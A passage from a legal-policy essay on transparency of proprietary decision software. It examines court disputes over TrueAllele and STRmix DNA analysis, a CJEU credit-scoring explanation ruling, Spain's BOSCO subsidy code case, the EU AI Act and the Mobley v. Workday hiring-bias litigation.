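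Parts of the court's reasoning are less secure. It wrote that Cybergenetics had run the same data through five other programs and that each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Perlin's article gives the figures:

| Program | Likelihood ratio for Anderson |
|---|---:|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1.71 thousand |
| Lab Retriever | 2.30 thousand |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |
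| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |

All six point towards Anderson, and the two that Perlin calls the most powerful come close to TrueAllele. But the lowest ratio is almost seven billion times smaller than TrueAllele's. The comparison is good evidence that TrueAllele did not identify the wrong man because of an error specific to it, but weaker evidence for the 11.5 trillion figure that a jury would have heard.

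The court also accepted Perlin's estimate that only one person in 146 trillion would match so strongly by chance. Nobody has observed an error rate that small by counting mistakes. Such an estimate is calculated statistically from the program's ratio, so a coding fault that inflated the ratio would also lower the estimated error rate. In a study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory, the observed false positive rate was 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000.

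New Jersey and the Third Circuit differ most over which experts' acceptance of TrueAllele matters. The New Jersey judges wanted to know whether computer scientists, as well as DNA specialists, accept it, and computer scientists expect someone independent to have examined the code. The Third Circuit considered only the field of forensic DNA identification. It worried that if software engineers' views counted here, they would have to count in every science that uses a computer.

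The two decisions also concern different legal questions. New Jersey gives criminal defendants unusually broad discovery, and its judges were deciding what Pickett could see before the reliability hearing ended. The Third Circuit was deciding whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury, and it wrote that "*Daubert* is not a criminal discovery device." Ellis had obtained the code with a subpoena, and the Third Circuit did not rule on that route. A defendant in Pennsylvania might still try it, although the court's description of Anderson's request as a "fishing expedition" would count against the defendant.

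Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele after a challenge, and says that higher courts upheld its reliability in all nine appeals on the subject. Pickett's appeal is not one of the nine because it concerned access to the code.

### When the laboratory is the weak point

The Minnesota case shows how a DNA result can fail in court even when nobody disputes the software. Exavier Porter, who was charged over a drive-by shooting, challenged the way the state laboratory had used the software, STRmix, on a swab from a pistol. The laboratory reported that the DNA was over 100 billion times more likely if he and four unknown people had contributed than if five unknown people had.

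An analyst must enter the number of people who contributed to a sample before STRmix can analyze it. The laboratory had approved the program for up to five people, and its analyst entered five. One locus on the swab showed ten alleles, which five people could produce only if each had two different alleles there and no two people shared one. But the swab came from an apartment where relatives had lived, and relatives share alleles more often than strangers do. A sixth contributor was a real possibility, and the laboratory did not use STRmix on six-person samples.

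Published research gave Judge Pamela King further reason for doubt. In one study, laboratories used their own procedures to count the contributors to a six-person mixture, and all undercounted. Sixty-nine percent counted four people, 28 percent counted five and 3 percent counted three. The Minnesota laboratory had tested STRmix on three five-person mixtures, none with more than nine alleles at a locus, and had no tests on six-person mixtures that the judge could rely on. The analyst did not testify, and her notes did not explain why she had settled on five contributors.

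The state replied that miscounting the contributors would hardly change the ratio for someone who had left much of the DNA. The Minnesota District Court considered this irrelevant because a six-person sample should never have gone into the program, and it excluded the result. It also excluded a result from the pistol's magazine, which was based on about 26 cells. That mixture was simpler, but the analyst could not say how or when Porter's DNA had got onto the magazine, and the judge thought a jury would give the result too much weight.

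Pickett's expert could have read every line of STRmix's code without discovering this problem, because it was in a number an analyst had entered. A proof of inference would not have revealed it either. Porter's lawyers found the problem in the laboratory's validation records and operating procedures, which were not trade secrets.

### A privilege for trade secrets

A New Jersey statute lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to reveal it in court unless the refusal would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice." The judges in Pickett's case accepted that TrueAllele's code was a trade secret and that he therefore had to prove he needed it. A California appeals court had applied a similar privilege more strictly in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). The trial judge in that murder case had excluded the TrueAllele evidence after Cybergenetics refused to disclose its code. The appeals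 court reversed, holding that the privilege applies in criminal cases and that Martell Chubbs had not shown that the code was necessary to his defence.

Rebecca Wexler argued in a 2018 *Stanford Law Review* article that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege. Judges can already reject requests for irrelevant material and protect relevant secrets with an order. The privilege would also let companies withhold relevant evidence unless the defendant can prove a need for it without having seen it. Trade secret law is meant to stop business rivals from taking each other's work, and a criminal defendant is not the company's rival. Companies suing each other regularly have to exchange source code under protective orders, so the privilege can leave a defendant facing prison with less access than a competitor would get in a civil suit.

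Vendors and prosecutors reply that a protective order cannot recover a secret once it has leaked. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. The Attorney General warned that forced disclosure could discourage the use of new technology in the state's courts, and pointed out that defendants benefit from TrueAllele. In 2020 Georgia's highest court upheld a new trial for a man named Gates after the program excluded him as a source of DNA on a belt and a tie used to bind a murder victim in the 1970s.

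The risk of a leak justifies strict terms, but not a refusal of access. STRmix lets defence experts inspect its code as a matter of policy and remains a leading product. The state conceded at oral argument in Pickett's appeal that disclosure would not harm its case. The strongest reply to Wexler is that reading code seldom reveals anything. If that is right, a defendant's request poses little threat to the vendor's reputation, and judges need no special privilege to deny a request unsupported by evidence.

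Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill in line with Wexler's position, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It would stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants and require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for testing forensic software. None of the three versions became law.

The federal judiciary's rules committee proposed a narrower change in August 2025, when it published a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, and took comments until February 2026. The draft would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to a machine's output when a party offers it without an expert. It would not require anyone to disclose source code, and it would not have affected Pickett or Anderson, because in both cases Perlin testified in support of the program he had helped create.

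## Credit scores in Austria and energy subsidies in Spain

In the American cases, people usually had to sue or face prosecution before anyone had to explain a score. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds private companies as well as public agencies, and it lets people ask for an explanation by writing to whoever holds their data. In 2025, courts ruled on two disputes over how far secrecy can limit what European law lets people see. An Austrian woman wanted to know why a credit-scoring firm had rated her too great a risk for a cheap phone contract, and a Spanish foundation wanted the source code of a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity.

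### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Austrian dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court calls the woman CK. A mobile operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

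CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. According to *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the firm treated the calculation logic and its exact data sources as secret.

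The firm had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting." Austria's Federal Administrative Court held in October 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the firm sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the firm had already met its obligations.

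CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed a contradiction. The information that the firm had given CK, including her score, indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
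- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that this information was true, which would require the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the list included the other people's data, with their names removed, CK could test whether the disclosed formula reproduced their scores.

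In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

### Who owes the explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

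The mobile operator had turned CK down, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score, so each could have said the other owed her the explanation. The CJEU had addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into or end a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the firm that has the formula. In Houston, by contrast, the school district owed the teachers due process, but SAS held the formula.

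### Why a formula may not be enough

The CJEU interpreted Article 15 in light of the information's purpose, which is to let a person give her point of view and contest the decision. She can't do either properly unless she understands the reasons for it, so the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, although the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force of its own.

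The judges held that a firm cannot meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Suppose that a firm uses 40 pieces of data, x₁ to x₄₀, to estimate the probability p that a customer will pay her bills:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₀x₄₀, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The operator refuses anyone with a p below 0.60. One customer has a z of 0.2, which gives a p of 0.55. If the firm sends her the formula and its 41 values of b, she has the whole rule but probably cannot tell why she was refused. If it tells her instead that her previous address would have raised z to 0.8 and p to 0.69, she learns that her address made the difference. She can then check whether the firm has the right address, or object to a rule that depends on where people live.

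The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU did not require this kind of explanation.

Stewart's proposal to let people submit altered inputs is similar, except that the person chooses what to alter, whereas the firm might choose under the CJEU's approach. Suppose either a different address or €200 more in monthly income would have reversed a refusal. The firm could truthfully mention only the income, and the customer would never learn that her address had counted against her. A court that accepts this kind of explanation should therefore specify which changes the firm must report, or let the customer pick some.

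The ruling gives some support to firms that want to keep their formulas secret, since the judges cited official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. But the judges objected to a bare formula because people cannot understand it, which is no reason to withhold it from someone who also gets a plain explanation. The Vienna expert had listed the formula, CK's data, her value for each factor and the intervals, and a specialist could use all four to recalculate her score. The CJEU did not require firms to disclose all four, but it did not rule this out.

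CK has a separate right to see the personal data the firm holds about her and to check that it is correct. This right covers the credit profile the firm produced for the operator, if the firm never showed it to her. The firm must also explain why the profile differed from the favourable score it had reported to her.

### When only the judge sees the secret

Austria's data protection act had a broad exception for secrets. Under section 4(6), a person generally had no right of access if it would endanger a business or trade secret of the firm or of someone else. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because EU law requires someone to weigh the interests in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. The judges set out a procedure to follow instead:

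1. A firm that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's rights against those of the firm and of anyone else affected.
3. It decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, and the outcome should not be a refusal to tell her anything.

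This takes the first decision about secrecy away from the firm. In *Loomis*, not even the judges saw the COMPAS formula. A European firm in Northpointe's position would have to show its formula to someone with the power to order disclosure. The risk of a leak is small, since the GDPR binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy even after they leave.

The procedure helps the person less if the authority decides not to show her the material. She can still correct her data, complain that the explanation is unclear, and object to any factor it mentions. Without seeing the formula, however, she cannot point out that it contradicts the explanation or contains a mistake, so she depends on the judge to notice. The judge hears about the formula only from the firm, unless the court appoints an expert, as the Vienna court did.

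The contradiction in CK's case came to light by luck, because the firm had reported a very good score to her even though the operator turned her down. If the firm had reported a mediocre score, the refusal would have looked consistent with it, and neither CK nor the court would have had an obvious reason to suspect a different calculation. Official review can also miss such a contradiction, since the City of Vienna had accepted the firm's word.

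The Vienna court had anticipated this problem. It asked the CJEU what rights a person keeps when only the court sees the trade secret, and whether she must at least receive the input data, the parameters, their influence on the score and the reasons for her rating. The CJEU answered that question together with several others and did not set a minimum for what she must receive.

EU law gives companies more access to confidential evidence when they sue each other over stolen trade secrets. Under Article 9 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, a court may restrict who sees confidential documents in such a lawsuit, but it must let at least one person from each party see them, along with the parties' lawyers. A business accused of stealing a scoring formula would therefore be able to see the documents, while a customer rejected on the basis of that formula has no such guarantee. Wexler criticized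 the same disparity in American criminal courts.

CK could still ask for her own expert to examine the formula under a duty of confidentiality, much as American experts do under protective orders. The CJEU relied on an earlier ruling that lets a court disclose material to the opposing party as far as that party needs it for an effective remedy. Her lawyers could argue that she cannot contest the score without such an examination.

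A zero-knowledge proof could help with one part of this dispute. The firm's claim that it gave these factors equal weight is a precise statement about a formula, so the firm could commit to its model and prove that the claim is true and that this model produced the result it sent to the operator. Some researchers have designed proofs for this purpose that accompany explanations. CK would still not know whether weighting socio-demographic data equally is a sensible way to predict who will pay a phone bill.

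CK had wanted a contract that would have cost €120 a year. In February 2025, more than five years after she had won a final decision in Austria, the CJEU sent her case back to the Vienna court to decide what information she should receive.

### BOSCO's red and green flags

Spain's *bono social* is an electricity discount for people the law classes as vulnerable consumers. Until December 31, 2026, it takes 42.5 or 57.5 percent off the bill, according to *Bono social eléctrico* (2026), a guide for applicants by the Spanish news site Qué! The larger discount is for people in greater need.

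A program called BOSCO decides who qualifies for the energy subsidy. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) describes how it works in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The law sets an income limit that depends on the size of the household and rises in special circumstances, such as disability or gender violence. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and certain pensioners who receive the minimum pension. An applicant sends her documents to her electricity supplier, which types her details into BOSCO on the ministry's website. The program checks them against official databases, including tax and social security records, and returns a green or red flag that the supplier must follow.

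This arrangement protects the applicant's privacy, because the supplier learns whether she qualifies without seeing the official records. But it also leaves her without a reason if BOSCO finds her ineligible, because it gives reasons only when it cannot complete a check. She may complain to the consumer services, but she would have to guess what went wrong.

Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, reported two faults in BOSCO. The program refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio wrote in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that it had shown the program denied the discount to people entitled to it. Civio found these problems without the source code but needed the code to find out whether there were others.

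In September 2018 it asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and anything else that would explain how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not reply, which Spanish law treats as a refusal. Five months later the national transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected as intellectual property. The ministry handed over two documents: a functional analysis of the program and a list of test cases describing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

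### Seven years of refusals

A judge in Madrid rejected Civio's claim to the code in December 2021. He thought the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly, so he saw no basis for the alleged errors. But a specification describes what programmers were supposed to build, not necessarily what they built. If the specification correctly said that a pensioner qualifies when her pension is no higher than the minimum, but the code accepted only pensions below the minimum, a pensioner on exactly the minimum would get a red flag. Reading the specification would not reveal the error, and neither would a test case with a lower pension.

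The judge also reasoned that a public body, not a computer program, grants or refuses the discount, and that an applicant could always challenge the result under the law. The government's lawyers later argued that a refused applicant has to prove that she meets the legal conditions, not that the program malfunctioned. This is largely right for an individual complaint, since a widow with the correct papers, for example, can show that she qualifies without reading any code.

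It does not help people who never complain. Suppose a fault wrongly rejects 5,000 of a million applicants, and 100 of those 5,000 complain successfully. The authorities would correct 100 decisions and leave 4,900 wrong. The Tribunal Supremo observed that errors multiply when a program makes the decisions.

The government's other main argument was security. A senior technology official warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws. They might then access records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence, use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or impersonate the ministry in scams. The National Court accepted these warnings in April 2024 and dismissed Civio's appeal.

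Civio had also asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that decides who qualifies. The judge in Madrid refused because Civio had raised this too late, and the government later insisted that its objections applied to the whole program. The request was more reasonable than either response suggests, because the eligibility rules are already public and an attacker would presumably be more interested in how BOSCO identifies its users and connects to other databases. In another case, a court could order an agency to release the eligibility code but withhold the code for identification and database connections.

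In November 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the government should release the code, as Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports. By then the transparency council had changed its position on public algorithms, and it stopped opposing Civio.

### Why the Supreme Court ordered access

On September 11, 2025, the Supreme Court overturned the earlier decisions and ordered the government to give Civio access to BOSCO's source code.

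Civio had conceded at the hearing that copyright protects the program. Spanish transparency law allows an agency to withhold information to protect intellectual property, but only if the restriction is justified and proportionate. The Supreme Court reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters little for software the state created because the law required it and does not sell in competition with anyone. A private credit bureau could fairly reply that its investment does depend on keeping its formula from competitors, so CK would not have won on this part of the ruling.

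The Supreme Court had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a security risk, but it could review the conclusions they drew from it. The state's cryptology centre had advised that releasing source code makes the vulnerabilities of *any* application more severe. If that were enough to justify withholding it, agencies would never have to release code. The lower courts had also failed to weigh the risk against the public's interest in checking the program.

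The judges added that outside scrutiny can reveal vulnerabilities in time to fix them, and noted that Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID. These are good arguments against a general rule of secrecy, but they are weaker for BOSCO, which connects to tax and social security records. The Supreme Court thought the government had described the risks too vaguely and that those risks concerned a narrow operation. The official's report did warn about connected databases, so an agency with a more detailed report might do better in a future case.

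The ministry's strongest alternative to disclosure was the explanation it had already given. The Supreme Court agreed that the GDPR's duty to explain an automated decision does not require disclosing source code, though it does not exclude it. For the BOSCO program, however, a functional explanation from its owner was not enough, because nobody could use it to check in detail whether the code followed the law.

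That conclusion was stronger because BOSCO gave rejected applicants no reasons and Spain had no independent authority to verify that such programs worked properly. A government could change both facts. If Spain appointed an auditor to inspect BOSCO and prove that the ministry ran the approved version, the government's lawyers could argue in the next case that releasing the code was no longer necessary. The Supreme Court left room for that argument by holding only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code.

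The ruling gives Civio, but not the general public, access to the code. The judges suggested that an agency could reduce the risk of misuse by forbidding the recipient to share the code, limiting its use or requiring confidentiality, but their order includes none of these conditions. If the ministry imposed them, Civio might be able to report that BOSCO wrongly rejects widows but not publish the lines of code that prove it.

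### An explanation for one person or code for a watchdog

CK and Civio won different things, and each would have been of limited use to the other.

| What to check | Explanation owed to CK | Source code owed to Civio |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | She can see and correct her own | The code contains no applicants' records |
| Program version | Only the authority or court can check | Civio needs evidence that the ministry runs the code it released |
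| Correctness of the code | Only the authority or court can check, unless it discloses the formula and code | Civio can check |
| Validity of the rule | She can object to the factors she learns about | Civio can compare the code with the published law |
| Reasons for the result | She must receive them in plain language | Civio can work them out only for someone whose data it knows |
| Who can correct it | The firm, the authority or a court | The ministry can fix the program, but each applicant must still seek her own discount |

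Reading the code is especially useful in Spain because there is a published rule to compare it with. If a widow qualifies under the law and the code rejects her, the code is wrong. Credit scoring has no such rule, since the firm writes its own formula and keeps it secret. An expert who read Dun & Bradstreet's code could tell whether it followed the firm's design, but would need data on who had paid their bills to judge whether the design was good.

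A refused applicant in Spain could use both rights. The country's data protection authority decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so she should be able to cite the CJEU's ruling and ask why the program rejected her. If she learns that it does not count her widow's pension, Civio could check the code to see whether it rejects every widow in the same position.

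Neither right ensures that the program Civio reads is the one used to assess the applicant. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use and won only seven years later. The ministry could let applicants check this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each version and attaching a proof of inference to each red or green flag. The applicant could then confirm that the released code had produced her result, and her supplier would still not see her tax records.

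### The AI Act and proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates another right to an explanation. A person affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

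Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which a human took part, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, which in CK's case would be the phone operator, not the firm that holds the formula. The article gives no right to the source code, applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and allows for exceptions under EU or national law.

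The AI Act may not cover BOSCO, because a recital excludes programs that simply carry out rules written entirely by people. That fairly describes BOSCO, which translates a legal test into code. If the Act does not apply, a Spanish applicant would have to rely on the GDPR and the transparency law. Dun & Bradstreet might make the same argument about a formula that gives a few factors equal weight, if its staff chose the weights by hand.

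Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those requirements would apply from December 2027 at the latest. The Commission did not propose postponing Article 86, although that article depends on the rules that define a high-risk system.

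At the same time, the Commission proposed rewriting the start of Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list when companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could then defend automated credit checks more easily, but customers would keep their right to contest the results.

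Another part of the proposal could matter more to someone like CK. It would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing her rights for purposes other than protecting her data. A lender might accuse a rejected applicant of such abuse if she was collecting evidence for a lawsuit. The CJEU's ruling would give her a good answer, because it treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

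## Job applicants and a vendor's private bias tests: Mobley v. Workday

A customer in the European Union can ask a company how its program reached an automated decision about her. Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, had to sue Workday, a California firm that makes hiring software, and the court has let Workday keep its own bias tests from his lawyers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and that all of them turned him down. Some rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. He argues that a program could infer his race from his résumé, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

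The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with those a job requires. Spotlight rates how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests people for recruiters to contact. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, and that the software therefore learns to prefer people who resemble current employees. They also allege that such tools can treat medical leave as a sign of poor health and screen people out for it. Workday denies discriminating. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

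### Discrimination law instead of due process

The Houston teachers could invoke due process because a public school district employed them. Workday is a private company, so Mobley relied on federal employment discrimination statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for race, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Under these statutes, a rejected applicant has no right to reasons or a hearing but can sue over a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. An employer can usually defend such a practice by showing a sound business reason for it.

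This kind of claim requires evidence about many other people. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint, partly because his own experience could not show a broad disparity. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) adds that the judge could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. Figures that the plaintiffs later took from a Workday witness help explain why his own experience was not enough. In 2024, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 3,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offers even without discrimination.

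Mobley amended his complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead but rejected the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025), not as his prospective employer.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, but they must get their evidence through discovery.

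In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, so applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. She reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

People could join only if they had applied to an employer that used the features. Workday told the court that publishing a list of these employers could harm its competitive position, HR Dive reported. Lin accepted that disclosure might harm the company. She had Workday give the list to an outside administrator instead, and applicants had to type in employers' names from memory for the administrator to check. An applicant who had forgotten an employer from 2021 might never learn that she could join.

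### The order of May 29, 2026

In the spring of 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday produce its bias tests and its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on those requests and two smaller ones on May 29.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Workday may withhold them as privileged |
| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Workday need not produce it |
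| Workday's own workforce and federal contractor records | Workday must produce them |
| Applicants' names and other application details | Moot, because the plaintiffs had said they did not need names |

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The plaintiffs cited *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege covers such communications but not the facts behind them. The plaintiffs argued that data scientists had written the test code and that a lawyer's involvement did not turn technical work into legal advice.

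Beeler agreed with the principle but did not think it settled the matter. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an account by a firm that defends employers, she drew on a 2004 ruling from Georgia that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be. For example, if a company's lawyers told its data scientists to compare applicants over 55 with those under 40 for warehouse jobs only, anyone who saw the dataset could infer where the lawyers expected trouble.

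Workday's in-house counsel swore that its lawyers had selected the data and that the purpose was legal advice, not business. Workday let only people who needed the material for that advice see it, and it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Beeler found that this showed more than "mere direction" by lawyers. She thought the tests were relevant, though not the best evidence of disparate impact. Privilege protects even relevant material.

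The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet." According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler disagreed because the company had invoked only the "mere existence" of the tests, and had done so outside the lawsuit. The plaintiffs also pointed out that Workday had shown its 2023 test data for Spotlight to an outside auditor, but this did not persuade Beeler either.

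A vendor may therefore tell customers that it tests its product for bias, even though a rejected applicant cannot find out which groups it compared, what measure it used or whether the product passed. A cryptographic fairness certificate would at least have to state the measure.

Privilege also blocks access more completely than trade secrecy does. Pickett's expert could examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order, but an opposing expert cannot see a test that a court has found privileged, even under such an order. Workday did not have to show that disclosure would help a competitor, and the applicants could not overcome the privilege by showing a strong need for the results.

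The raw facts were still open to discovery in principle, but Workday did not have to produce its customers' data. Under the federal rules, a party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control." Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contract let Workday disclose that data when the law required it, but customers could go to court to block the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand.

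The plaintiffs could subpoena the employers instead, but some employers replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler noticed that this sent the plaintiffs in a circle and encouraged the parties to work together. Even a cooperative employer could supply only its own records, and more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

Workday did have to produce its EEO-1 reports, in which large employers count their staff by job category, sex and race, and its records for the federal office that checks government contractors for discrimination. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so Beeler thought the records could show whether it knew of possible disparities. The EEO-1 reports are a weak substitute for the tests because they count a company's employees, not the applicants it rejected, and do not record age or disability.

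### The case for the privilege

A company that could not test for bias in confidence would have a reason not to test at all. Suppose Workday's lawyers suspect that a feature marks down applicants with career breaks. A test could confirm the problem and let the company fix it, but a cautious lawyer might advise against testing if the result would go straight to opposing counsel. Bias tests are also easy to misread, because a lawyer may deliberately set up the harshest comparison to see how bad a claim could look. Favro, in *AI Governance*, stresses that the protection for these tests has conditions. Courts have refused to treat other AI records as privileged where lawyers had little or no part in making them, and a company that circulates its tests widely can lose the protection.

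On this view, the plaintiffs lose nothing that belongs to them, since their own expert can run any comparison she likes on the applicants' records. That is the weakest step in the argument here, because the same order left the plaintiffs to collect those records employer by employer.

Workday is also limited in how it can use the tests. Houston Harbaugh warns its clients that a company that argues in court that its tests found no bias will put the privilege over the underlying data at risk. Workday had made no such argument, but the company chooses whether to make it and will prefer to if the results are good. The firm also advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. A company that follows this advice can learn privately what a public audit is likely to find before it commissions one.

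### From the summer to December 2026

Lin left Beeler's ruling in place on June 24, calling it "well-reasoned." Two days earlier she had let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under this statute Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute. Law360's list of developments in the case up to July, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, includes no ruling on the source code of the screening tools.

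On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." Workday says two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues that for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

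An applicant has no obvious way to answer that last point, because her rejection email does not show whether the employer had switched on Spotlight that week. The employer's records might show this, but she would have to obtain them first.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained in discovery does not include it. Workday's own contracts helped create the gap in the evidence that it is now using, though the gap may also exist because many employers avoid asking applicants their age. The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame for some of the delay. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), a January order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" in discovery for seven months.

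Workday is less persuasive when it notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. With one offer for every 13 applications, most applicants would report mainly rejection and silence from any group of employers. It would be more useful to know whether the gap between older and younger applicants' success rates is wider at employers that had enabled the features. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

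### New York City's published ratios

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which makes employers publish some of the bias-test information that Workday may withhold. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. The notice must come ten business days before the employer uses the tool.

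The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

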